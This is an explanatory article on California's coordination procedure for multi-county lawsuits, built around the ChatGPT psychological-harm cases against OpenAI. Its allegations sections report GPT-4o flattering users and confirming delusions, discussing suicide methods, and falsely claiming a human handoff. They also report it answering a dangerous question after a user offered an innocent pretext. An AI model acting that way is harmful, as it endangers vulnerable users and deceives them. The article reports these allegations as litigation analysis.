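# ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431): how California put the psychological-harm lawsuits against OpenAI under one judge

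## How California puts lawsuits from different counties before one judge

JCCP 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, is a group of California lawsuits in which families and former users blame OpenAI's chatbot for suicides, delusions and other psychological harm. Judge Ethan P. Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court manages them all. The group had twelve suits when it formed in February 2026 and, according to a local report, 33 on 1 December.

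JCCP stands for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. The Judicial Council of California, chaired by the state's Chief Justice, makes rules for the state's courts. Each of California's 58 counties has its own trial court, called the superior court, and a judge in Los Angeles does not have to follow a ruling by a judge in San Francisco. People with the same complaint against the same company can therefore get opposite rulings. Coordination puts their suits before a single judge, while each suit keeps its own parties, claims and judgment. In a mid-2025 copy of the council's *Civil Case Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) Log*, ten of the 16 newest coordination petitions concerned wages and working hours. Others concerned the lung disease silicosis, Google's Incognito browsing mode and a custody dispute.

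The ChatGPT suits draw on tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with injuries. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the company was. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product, so every copy has it. Failure to warn means selling a product without adequate notice of a danger the seller knew or should have known about. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that hurts someone. Wrongful death is a claim by close relatives for their own losses when someone's wrongful act kills a family member. Relatives often also sue in the dead person's place, bringing claims that person could have brought while alive. For this reason, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Karen Enneking as suing both individually and as "successor-in-interest" to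 Joshua Enneking.

Suppose three people, one each in Fresno, Santa Clara and San Diego counties, say that the same model of space heater caught fire and burned them. Each sues the manufacturer in their home county. All three suits depend on whether the heater's design is unsafe, but they differ in how badly the plaintiff was hurt and whether the owner had left a towel on the heater.

### The petition

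Section 404 of the California Code of Civil Procedure covers civil suits that share a common question of fact or law and are pending in different courts, which in practice means different counties. The presiding judge of any of those courts may petition for coordination, as may all the plaintiffs or all the defendants in any one of the suits. A party that cannot get everyone on its side to join the petition must first get a presiding judge's permission. Only such parties may use the permission route, although first-time petitioners often think they can choose it freely, according to the Judicial Council of California's guide *Civil Case Coordination*.

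That test concerns only a single suit. If the Fresno plaintiff sued alone, she can petition by herself and include the Santa Clara and San Diego suits, even if the people who brought them object. This is how seven sets of ChatGPT plaintiffs could ask to coordinate eight suits, although the family that brought the eighth opposed coordination.

The petitioner also has to show that the suits are complex. Under Rule 3.400 of the California Rules of Court (2025), a complex case is one that "requires exceptional judicial management" to spare the court and the parties unnecessary burdens, move the case along, keep costs reasonable and help everyone make sound decisions. The court considers whether the case is likely to involve:

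- many time-consuming motions before trial on difficult or novel legal issues;
- a large number of witnesses or documents;
- many parties with separate lawyers;
- related suits in other counties, states or countries, or in federal court;
- a lot of supervision by the judge after judgment.

Courts provisionally treat some kinds of claim as complex without that inquiry. These include mass torts, in which many people claim injury from the same product or event, unless the court has handled so many similar claims that managing them has become routine. Three suits over burns from a heater might not qualify. If they don't, a party asks one of the three courts to take the other two suits, and the Chief Justice is not involved. But suppose the heater litigation involves a dozen expert witnesses and a million internal emails.

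The petitioner then submits the petition to the Chief Justice, who chairs the Judicial Council, with a legal memorandum and a sworn declaration of the facts that make the suits complex and suitable for coordination. There is no fee. Within five calendar days, the petitioner must prove that every party in every suit has received the papers and that a notice is on file in each court. After roughly 30 to 60 days of processing, the Chief Justice assigns a coordination motion judge or authorizes a presiding judge to pick one.

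Filing a petition does not by itself pause the lawsuits. Any party can ask for a stay, an order that pauses some or all of a suit. Under Rule 3.515, the judge deciding that request must consider whether a trial is close and whether a final judgment in one suit would settle an issue for the others. Without a stay, the lawyers keep exchanging documents and arguing motions in their home courts. But once a court receives the order assigning a motion judge, it may not start a trial or enter judgment in an included suit unless the trial had already begun. The motion judge can also reject a petition because a trial is imminent. The Judicial Council therefore advises that a party who wants a trial postponed is usually safer asking the home court.

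The California Court of Appeal's *Keenan v. Superior Court* (1980) established that the coordination process can take priority over another judge's orders even when no stay is in force. A Piper aircraft had crashed on take-off from South Lake Tahoe in 1977, leading to three suits in Los Angeles County and two in El Dorado County. On 21 January 1980 the Chief Justice assigned a coordination motion judge. Four days later, with no stay in force, a different Los Angeles judge transferred the three local suits to El Dorado. The appeal court ordered the transfer reversed because, in its view, the second judge had intruded on cases that the Chief Justice had already assigned to another judge.

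### What the motion judge decides

A coordination motion judge decides whether the suits are complex and whether one judge should hear them together, but does not decide who should win.

More related suits may emerge before the hearing. Under Rule 3.531, a party to an included suit must promptly report any related suit in which that party is also named or its lawyer has appeared. The reported suit is added to the hearing if all parties agree or the motion judge orders it. Four of the twelve ChatGPT suits were added this way. Opponents of coordination must file their arguments at least nine court days before the hearing, as must supporters under Rule 3.526.

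The standard is in section 404.1. The judge asks whether having one judge hear all the suits "for all purposes" would promote the ends of justice, and takes seven considerations into account:

- whether the question the suits share is the dominant one and matters to the litigation;
- the convenience of the parties, witnesses and lawyers;
- how far along each suit is, and how much work the lawyers have already done;
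- the efficient use of court buildings and staff;
- the courts' calendars;
- the drawbacks of having several judges repeat one another's work or contradict one another;
- how likely the suits are to settle without further litigation if the judge refuses coordination.

The statute assigns no weights to these considerations, and they can easily conflict. Three judges deciding separately whether the same heater is unsafe would waste effort and might disagree, which favors coordination. But if the Fresno suit were nearly ready for trial while the other two had barely begun, the Fresno plaintiff would have a good argument for keeping that suit separate.

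Under the statute, the settlement factor is how likely the suits are to settle without coordination, since suits that are about to settle anyway have little need for a new judge. This is easy to confuse with a point in the Judicial Council of California's fact sheet *Civil Case Coordination* (2014), which lists a greater chance of settlement among the benefits of coordination. In the ChatGPT litigation, the petitioners and OpenAI both argued that the suits met the standard, while two other plaintiffs opposed coordination.

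If the motion judge grants the petition, the petitioner files the order in every suit. Under Rule 3.529, that filing automatically stays each suit until a coordination trial judge gives directions. Meanwhile, the motion judge can handle urgent matters, such as protecting a party's rights, but cannot start a trial or enter judgment. If the motion judge denies the petition, the suits continue in their current courts, and any stay the judge had imposed ends ten days after the order is filed.

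The order granting coordination also determines which appellate district will hear appeals. California divides its Court of Appeal into districts, and when the suits come from more than one, Rule 3.505 requires the motion judge to choose one. Rule 3.530 also requires the judge to recommend a superior court as the site for the coordinated proceedings. The factors include the number of suits in each place, whether the litigation in one court is at an advanced stage, the location of witnesses and evidence, the parties' principal places of business, their lawyers' offices, and how easy it is to travel to the site and find lodging. For the ChatGPT suits, the motion judge chose San Francisco and the First Appellate District.

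The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Case Coordination Policies Summation* (2024) treats the motion judge's recommendation of where the suits should be heard as advice that the Chief Justice considers and may decline. Section 404.3 seems to give the motion judge the final say, because it has the Chief Justice assign a judge to hear the suits "in the site or sites the assigned judge finds appropriate." The *Keenan* court took a similar view to the Council's when a motion judge went further and nominated a particular colleague. It held that the nomination would have whatever effect the Chief Justice saw fit to give it.

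### What the trial judge does

Assigning the coordination trial judge takes about three weeks. The motion judge and trial judge are assigned separately. One person can serve as both, but in JCCP 5431 Stephen M. Murphy ruled on the petition as motion judge, and Schulman received the suits as trial judge.

Rule 3.540 gives the trial judge, on assignment, the same powers over each suit as a judge of its home court, so a judge in San Jose can rule on a motion in the San Diego heater suit. The trial judge must hold a case management conference within 45 days. At the conference, the judge can appoint liaison counsel (lawyers who relay communications between the court and everyone on their side), set timetables for motions and discovery, arrange early rulings on legal questions that might dispose of the suits, and set up a central store for evidence.

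A coordination judge's powers extend through trial. California venue law ordinarily sets a trial's location by facts such as where a defendant lives or where the events took place. The California Court of Appeal held in *Keenan* that a coordination judge is not bound by those limits and can hold hearings and trials at any suitable site in the state, considering the convenience of the people involved and the efficient use of the courts. So the San Jose judge could try the San Diego heater suit in San Diego, near the doctors who treated the burns, and keep the other two in San Jose.

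Under Rule 3.545, the trial judge can end a suit by settlement, dismissal, summary judgment (a ruling without trial that one side must win) or judgment, or can send it back to its original court to be closed there. Suits can also return to their original courts before they are finished. In *Pesses v. Superior Court* (1980), people suing the airline PSA wanted their damages trials moved back to their own county because the parties had agreed on liability, the only issue their suits shared. The rules they relied on allowed a return if all sides consented or, over an objection, if circumstances relevant to coordination had materially changed. Plaintiffs in any coordinated group can make the same argument once the common issues are resolved.

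The procedure for ending an entire coordinated proceeding has been less clearly defined. The Civil and Small Claims Advisory Committee has proposed a new Rule 3.546 to set one out, after a superior court judge with long experience of coordination raised the problem. The state pays for the assigned judge, staff and facilities under section 404.8 of the California Code of Civil Procedure (2009), using money appropriated to the Judicial Council.

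### Later suits, challenges to the judge and review

If a fourth heater owner sues after coordination, the request to add the suit, known as an add-on case, goes to the coordination trial judge under Rule 3.544, without a new petition to the Chief Justice. The judge applies the same seven considerations. A party who objects has 10 days to give notice of opposition and then 15 more to file its arguments. If someone files a new petition that overlaps with an existing group, the Chief Justice can send it to the same trial judge under Rule 3.532 to decide as an add-on request.

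A request to add cases to a coordinated group can cover far more suits than an ordinary petition. In May 2016, Ford asked to add 467 suits to a coordinated group of warranty claims against it, according to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Ford Motor Co. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*.

California also lets each side in a civil case remove one judge without proving prejudice. A party or lawyer swears that they believe the judge is prejudiced, and if the paperwork is in order and on time, the judge has to step aside. In a coordination proceeding, the deadline is 20 days after service of the order assigning the judge. Rule 3.516 treats all plaintiffs in the coordinated suits as one side and all defendants as the other.

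The California Court of Appeal held in *Prescription Opioid Cases* (2020) that each side gets only one challenge to a judge for the entire coordinated proceeding. Local governments suing opioid manufacturers and distributors had used theirs to remove a motion judge in May 2019. When they tried to remove the trial judge that October, he refused to step aside, and the court upheld his refusal. They could have saved their challenge by accepting the motion judge. Under this rule, one family's lawyer can use up the challenge for all the ChatGPT plaintiffs.

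A party unhappy with a coordination order can ask the Court of Appeal for a writ of mandate, a command to the lower court to change what it did. Under section 404.6, the party has 20 days to petition after being served with written notice of the order's entry, and the superior court can extend that by up to ten days. The Court of Appeal need not hear the matter in full. In April 2016, it summarily denied a petition from several plaintiffs in the Ford litigation, who argued that theirs were simple warranty cases that happened to have the same defendant.

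### Consolidation, class actions and federal MDLs

If all three heater owners had sued in Fresno County, the court there could have consolidated the suits itself, without the Judicial Council. Under Rule 3.350, a party seeking consolidation files a notice in each case listing all the cases, and files the supporting papers only in the lowest-numbered case. Consolidation can join suits more closely than coordination does. A court may order a joint trial and otherwise keep the suits separate, or it may merge them into one action with one judgment.

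In a class action, one heater owner, or a few, would sue on behalf of everyone who bought the model. If the judge approved the class, the result would generally bind every member who had not opted out. Class actions work well for nearly identical claims, such as refunds of the purchase price. Burns are harder to handle this way, and suicides harder still, because the cause of each injury and the size of each loss must be proved separately. Coordination leaves those questions to be decided in each case. The San Diego plaintiff keeps her own lawyer, can turn down a settlement that the other two plaintiffs accept, and may lose even if they win.

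The closest equivalent to a JCCP in the federal courts is multidistrict litigation, or MDL. If the three heater owners had sued in federal court in Fresno, San Jose and San Diego, which are in three different federal districts, a panel of seven federal judges could have sent the suits to one judge for pretrial work. A JCCP and an MDL can proceed at the same time over the same product. Several of the California opioid suits moved to federal court and joined an MDL in Ohio, and two of them, from Kern County and the city of El Monte, later returned to the state system.

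An MDL judge can manage discovery, rule on motions and end a suit by dismissal or summary judgment. The federal statute requires the panel to send each surviving suit back to the court it came from by the end of the pretrial stage, and in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998) the US Supreme Court held that an MDL judge cannot avoid this by assigning a transferred suit to his or her own court. MDL judges can therefore try only suits that belonged in their own district from the start or whose parties consent. A California coordination trial judge can try suits from other counties without that consent. The judge with the heater suits could try San Diego's first, in whichever county made sense, enter judgment, and then try Fresno's.

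## August to November 2025: eight lawsuits over GPT-4o in two counties

The litigation began on 26 August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, from Orange County, California, had died by suicide on 11 April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against the company. The Raines' lawyers were from Edelson PC, a plaintiffs' firm with offices in Chicago and San Francisco, and the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that sues technology companies.

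In October 2024, the Tech Justice Law Project had worked with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm, on a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company. The two groups recount this history in the memorandum supporting the coordination petition, which the San Francisco Superior Court later granted. They say the project started preparing a case against OpenAI in the summer of 2025, drawing heavily on the Character.AI work, and then teamed up with Edelson.

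That partnership lasted less than three months. MLex's *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines filed an amended complaint in October. The original complaint listed the Tech Justice Law Project after Edelson's San Francisco office, but the *First Amended Complaint* does not list it, so the project had probably left by then. It had certainly left by 14 November, the date of the memorandum, in which it took credit for helping with "all aspects of the preparation and filing" of the original complaint. Edelson PC's (2026) account of the case does not mention the project. Neither gives a reason for the split.

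On 6 November, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project announced seven more suits. The Lanier Law Firm joined them on one, brought by the parents of Zane Shamblin. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* noted that all seven sets of plaintiffs had filed *pro se*, meaning without a lawyer, but had given the Social Media Victims Law Center's address. The Center and the Tech Justice Law Project appeared as the plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordination petition eight days later.

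Lawyers filed four of the November suits in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. The people harmed lived in Texas, Georgia, Florida, Oregon, Wisconsin, North Carolina and Ontario, but the plaintiffs could sue in California because OpenAI has its headquarters there and Altman lives there. If the lawyers had filed all seven suits in San Francisco, that court could have consolidated them with the Raines' suit.

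All eight suits allege strict product liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. They also invoke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that law, the Shamblins make the unusual argument that ChatGPT in effect practices psychotherapy without a license, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The table lists each suit's additional claims. SMVLC is the Social Media Victims Law Center and TJLP is the Tech Justice Law Project.

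| Person harmed, age | County of suit | Alleged harm | Additional claims | Lawyers, mid-November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | San Francisco | Suicide, April 2025 | Wrongful death | Edelson |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | San Francisco | Suicide, June 2025 | Wrongful death; encouraging suicide | SMVLC, TJLP |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Los Angeles | Suicide, July 2025 | Wrongful death; encouraging suicide; manslaughter | SMVLC, TJLP, Lanier |
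| Joshua Enneking, 26 | San Francisco | Suicide, August 2025 | Wrongful death; encouraging suicide | SMVLC, TJLP |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Los Angeles | Delusions, then suicide | Wrongful death; encouraging suicide | SMVLC, TJLP |
| Hannah Madden, 32 | Los Angeles | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, financial loss | None | SMVLC, TJLP |
| Allan Brooks, 48 | Los Angeles | Delusions, damage to career and finances | None | SMVLC, TJLP |
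| Jacob Irwin, 30 | San Francisco | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, psychiatric hospitalization | None | SMVLC, TJLP |

Two details in the table differ from parts of the memorandum. The memorandum gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another; the filing announcement by the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) gives 26. The memorandum also lists wrongful death among the claims of Madden and Irwin, who are both alive, but elsewhere refers to only five wrongful-death suits.

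Manslaughter and encouraging suicide are crimes in California, but here they form part of civil claims. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court can presume that someone who broke a law meant to protect people was careless. According to Tech Justice Law, the Shamblins are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter.

### What the plaintiffs allege

The accounts below are allegations. Many of them quote conversations with ChatGPT.

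In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), the Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it he felt lonely and empty, and in December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. His parents allege that ChatGPT then discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign and offered to draft a suicide note. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it.

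Some of the Raines' evidence comes from OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm and other risks. They allege that it flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation. They also say that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. ChatGPT's total presumably includes messages urging Adam to call a crisis line, which weakens the comparison. The software also gave a photograph he uploaded on his last day a self-harm score of 0%. That score suggests that the safeguards were faulty, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's systems had recognized the danger in the image.

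Amaurie Lacey, from Georgia, used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His father alleges that on the day Amaurie died, ChatGPT did not immediately answer a dangerous question, but did so after he gave an innocent reason for asking. Zane Shamblin, who had a master's degree from Texas A&M University, talked to ChatGPT for about four hours immediately before his death. His parents allege that it praised his farewell note and told him "i love you." They also allege that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there.

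Joshua Enneking asked ChatGPT what would make human reviewers report a conversation to the authorities. It replied that this was rare and usually happened only with specific, imminent plans. His mother, Karen Enneking, alleges that he then described such a plan and waited hours for help, but none came.

Joe Ceccanti's case involves both delusion and suicide. He used ChatGPT to help plan a nature sanctuary in Oregon with his wife, Jennifer "Kate" Fox. She alleges that ChatGPT began answering as a conscious being called SEL and praising his theories about time and space. He stopped using it at her urging, but he had a psychiatric breakdown and went to the hospital. He later resumed using ChatGPT and gave up therapy. A friend helped him stop using ChatGPT a second time shortly before he died.

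Hannah Madden, from North Carolina, first used ChatGPT for writing and translation, then began asking it about spirituality. She alleges that it posed as divine beings, encouraged her to quit her job and dismissed her worries about debt. She later faced bankruptcy and eviction.

Allan Brooks, who had founded a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain pi. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) on his behalf alleges that he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT over 21 days. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. With its help, he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, among others.

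Brooks finally described his discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which estimated the chance that it was real at close to 0%. This helps his case because it suggests a chatbot could have given him a safer answer. But Gemini was responding to a summary, without weeks of earlier conversation.

Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, similarly became convinced that he had found a way to travel faster than light. In late May 2025 he sent ChatGPT 1,460 messages in 48 hours. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Irwin, a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions" months before he sued. He says he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, but the stays he gives dates for add up to fewer than 60.

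### The shared case against GPT-4o

The plaintiffs in all eight suits blame the design of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Their lawyers describe the same features in almost the same words. The Raines allege in their complaint that Adam's death was "not a glitch" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices, and the November complaints contain nearly identical sentences. The Tech Justice Law Project worked on both the Raine suit and the November suits.

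The plaintiffs argue that the features reinforced one another. ChatGPT's memory saved details from one conversation and used them in later ones, and the Raines allege that OpenAI turned it on by default. Irwin's saved memories included a breakup, a deep depression and "multiple major breakthroughs," among them his supposed faster-than-light drive, so his delusion became part of the context for ChatGPT's later answers.

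The plaintiffs also object to ChatGPT's human-like manner. When Shamblin asked early on how it was doing, it replied that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. His parents allege that ChatGPT began using slang and terms of endearment after GPT-4o arrived. The Raines say phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you" can lead teenagers to mistake generated text for real care.

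The lawsuits also target sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT's answer began, "Not even remotely crazy." ChatGPT often invited users to continue by offering a diagram, another test or more time to talk, and it was available at any hour. The Raines allege that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

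The suits differ on when the problems began. Brooks and Irwin emphasize April 2025, when OpenAI expanded the memory feature and admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic." OpenAI said it had rolled back that update, but Brooks's conversations about mathematics began in May, so he has to show that the rollback failed or that the model's other features were enough to harm him. Adam Raine died on 11 April after months of conversations, so his parents' case depends much more on the model as it was in 2024 and early 2025. In the memorandum, the petitioners did not mention this difference and stated that all eight suits involved the same version of the product and harm "in or after April 2025."

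The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of rushing its safety testing. According to Edelson PC, Altman learned that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous failures. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later acknowledged that the process had been "squeezed."

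OpenAI's own test results are more direct evidence. In August 2025, it published a safety report for its next model, GPT-5, that also included scores for GPT-4o. In the category covering instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions but 73.5% in longer conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, even though it had designed the model for long conversations. The scores are consistent with that, but they do not show what other tests OpenAI ran before launching GPT-4o.

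The Raines also point to a conflict in OpenAI's Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. The spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but it also required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and, the Raines allege, barred it from asking users what they meant. If that reading is right, ChatGPT could not check whether an ambiguous request was dangerous before deciding whether to refuse it.

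Under California law, a plaintiff can prove that a design is defective by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The Raines argue both. On the second, they say that OpenAI already had a safer alternative, because ChatGPT refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books but continued conversations about suicide. Refusing to reproduce a book is simpler, however, because abruptly ending a conversation with someone in distress could itself do harm.

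All eight sets of plaintiffs want money and changes to ChatGPT. They sued three OpenAI companies and Altman personally. The Raines also sued unnamed employees and investors who they allege helped get GPT-4o released early. The other seven planned to add unnamed defendants later.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

At first OpenAI said little about the allegations. It offered the Raines its sympathy and, on the day they sued, published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In response to the November suits, OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025).

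On 25 November, OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' complaint. The company called Adam's death "a tragedy" but wrote that the full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm," including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating back several years before he first used it. He had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to a passage quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

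The Raines acknowledge in their complaint that ChatGPT pointed Adam to help, "sometimes adding perfunctory crisis resources," but say it then continued to discuss suicide. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether those referrals were adequate when the conversation kept going. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would not settle what caused his death, because the Raines allege that GPT-4o's defects were "a substantial factor," which allows for other causes.

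According to TechSpot, OpenAI also claimed that the harm resulted, "in whole or in part," from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT." The company argued that he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also cited a clause telling users not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information."

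"Unforeseeable" is the hardest part of this argument to defend, because OpenAI had written rules for requests about self-harm and its moderation software had a category for them. The clause about relying on ChatGPT's output also has limited force, since the Raines' main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted Adam, not that it gave him false information. Their lawyer has blamed "months of encouragement from ChatGPT" (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*).

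In a blog post about the case, OpenAI objected that the Raines had quoted selectively from Adam's chats. That caution is fair for all eight suits, because their public accounts rely heavily on short excerpts chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Brooks, however, also has a message from an OpenAI support agent, who told him, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center, that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement."

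## November 2025 to January 2026: the request, OpenAI's support and two families' objection

On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing the seven new suits, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the Judicial Council to put all eight cases before one judge. They called the proposed group "In re: ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation." In their memorandum, now in the San Francisco Superior Court's file with the later order, they asked for a finding that the cases were complex and for the coordination to also cover similar California suits filed in the future.

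The lawyers seem to have written the request in a hurry. They misdated the Raine suit to August 2026 and counted their own cases against OpenAI as six in one paragraph and seven in the next. They also spent more than two pages on ChatGPT's popularity and dangers. This has little to do with whether one judge should hear the suits, except that a product with 67.7 million weekly users in the United States could produce many more plaintiffs.

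Having the cases treated as complex was the easier part of the request. The court rules provisionally treat mass torts as complex, and the lawyers said they were investigating dozens of other potential claims. Eight suits are few for a mass tort, but more followed. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) puts the count at 33.

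### Common questions and the two precedents

The petitioners' main argument for coordination was that every suit involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product. The few differences they acknowledged were that five suits were for wrongful death, two concerned minors, and four relied on alleged breaches of criminal law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, later reprinted their list of differences.

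The list omits what happened to each person, which may matter most at trial. The lawyers described all five deaths in the same words, as the result of harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death." But the Raines' complaint is mainly about a boy who confided suicidal thoughts, while Joe Ceccanti allegedly lost touch with reality before he died. Allan Brooks, who is alive, allegedly suffered delusions. Evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o would be useful in every suit, but evidence about what caused each injury would overlap much less.

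California law allows courts to coordinate suits that are not identical, and the petitioners cited two appeal rulings to show how much the suits can differ. The older ruling concerned breast-implant suits pending in more than 20 counties. In October 1992, Judge Robert O'Neill of San Diego refused to coordinate them because they involved different implants, designs, warnings, defendants, theories of defect, types of failure and injuries. He also thought hundreds of cases would overwhelm any one county. He planned instead to suggest that the five counties with the most suits cooperate through a steering committee.

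The Court of Appeal reversed him in *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court (Hogan)* (1992). Justice Froehlich wrote that pretrial work would go better under one judge, because nearly all the plaintiffs blamed a defective implant and most made the same legal claims. The coordinating judge could deal with the differences later, for example by separating out the 60 or so suits that were mainly against doctors if the doctors showed that their position was unique.

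The ChatGPT petitioners had a better argument than the implant makers that their cases shared common questions. One group of companies made the chatbot, and all eight sets of plaintiffs object to the same features. But much of the reasoning in *McGhan* depends on the number of suits. The manufacturers counted about 600, and their opponents conceded at least 300. Froehlich wanted to spare all six of the state's appellate districts a "firestorm of paperwork." The petitioners quoted his phrase about easing a "logjam of cases," but they had only eight suits in two counties.

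They also misstated a basic fact about *McGhan*, writing that the plaintiffs had sought coordination. The manufacturers sought it, and plaintiffs' lawyers and lawyers for some of the doctors opposed it. The mistake does not affect the legal test, but it obscures the fact that a company facing hundreds of suits may have good reasons to want a single judge.

Ford Motor Company also wanted coordination in the petitioners' other main precedent. In February 2016, Judge Emilie Elias coordinated about 470 suits over the transmission in certain Fiesta and Focus cars. The owners had sued under California's lemon law, which gives buyers remedies for cars that dealers cannot fix. When Ford asked to add 467 more suits, the coordination trial judge, Kenneth Freeman, refused, mainly because each car had its own faults and repair history. The California Court of Appeal ordered him to add them, except any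 that were unsuitable because of an imminent trial or other special feature.

The petitioners presented the Ford ruling as approval for coordinating suits with many individual issues. That reading is fair, but the court's first reason was the narrower one that Elias had already coordinated matching cases, and Freeman could not in effect overrule her by refusing "more of the same." This reasoning did not help the ChatGPT petitioners, because no judge had yet ruled on whether to coordinate their suits.

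The court's second reason did help. The court said it would have reached the same result without Elias's order, because all the owners needed evidence about the transmission's design and what Ford knew about its defects. Ford had already produced more than two million pages of documents in federal class actions. The owners opposed adding the suits, but their lawyers had proposed a detailed plan for gathering the common evidence.

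The petitioners overlooked a passage that helped their case, in which Freeman explained his refusal by contrasting the Ford suits with product liability cases. In product liability cases, he said, he could limit discovery to the alleged defect and decide whether the design was at fault. So even the judge whose refusal was overturned thought that suits like those against OpenAI were suitable for coordination. The appeal court also described product liability cases brought by many individual plaintiffs as a recognized type of complex litigation, and added that a case can be complex without raising difficult or novel legal questions.

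In both precedents, the appeal judges decided whether coordination was appropriate without deferring to the judge below, so a motion judge who refused the ChatGPT petition would have risked a reversal. But nothing in the precedents prevented the judge from coordinating only some of the eight ChatGPT suits. Ford had originally asked to coordinate more than 775 suits from 44 counties, and Elias took only those from nine.

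### Convenience, timing and court calendars

The petitioners argued that coordination would save witnesses from testifying repeatedly about the same things. This is persuasive for OpenAI's executives and engineers, who could otherwise have to testify in eight separate suits, and for experts on chatbots, several of whom the lawyers had already hired. It is less persuasive for relatives, friends and doctors, who each know about only one of the people harmed. Many of them presumably live in the states where those people lived, such as Texas, Georgia and Wisconsin, so it matters little to them whether a judge sits in Los Angeles or San Francisco.

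Travel is not a strong objection to coordination either. In the Ford case, Freeman worried about people traveling to Los Angeles from San Diego and other counties, but the appeals court pointed to electronic filing and hearings by telephone or video. Froehlich suggested in 1992 that lawyers share documents over a computer network or, failing that, by fax.

Coordination offered the plaintiffs' lawyers a limited gain, because the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented seven of the eight sets of plaintiffs and could already share work across those suits. It would mainly bring in Edelson, the Raines' firm, and require OpenAI to deal with both groups of lawyers on one timetable.

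The petitioners wrote that all eight cases were in their "infancy," that OpenAI had not answered any of the complaints, and that discovery had not begun. This was plausible for the seven suits they had filed the previous week, but the claim about discovery appears to be wrong for the Raines' case.

Above the Law's *OpenAI asks grieving family for funeral guest list pictures videos* (2025) covered one of OpenAI's demands for documents in October, weeks before the petition. According to Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, which draws on a *Financial Times* report, OpenAI had asked for all documents about memorial services for Adam, including videos, photographs, eulogies, invitation lists and guestbooks. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment." The petitioners' lawyers no longer represented the Raines, which may explain why they missed the demand. Their statement that OpenAI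 had not answered a complaint also went out of date within two weeks, when the company answered the Raines' complaint.

The Ford ruling offers some support for giving weight to the Raines' head start. In it, the California Court of Appeal accepted that coordination can cause delay and costly repetition when lawyers have already done extensive work on a case or have a trial date. Ford had initially left out nine suits because their trials were due before 15 April 2016. But those suits were close to trial, while the Raines' suit was less than three months old when the petition arrived.

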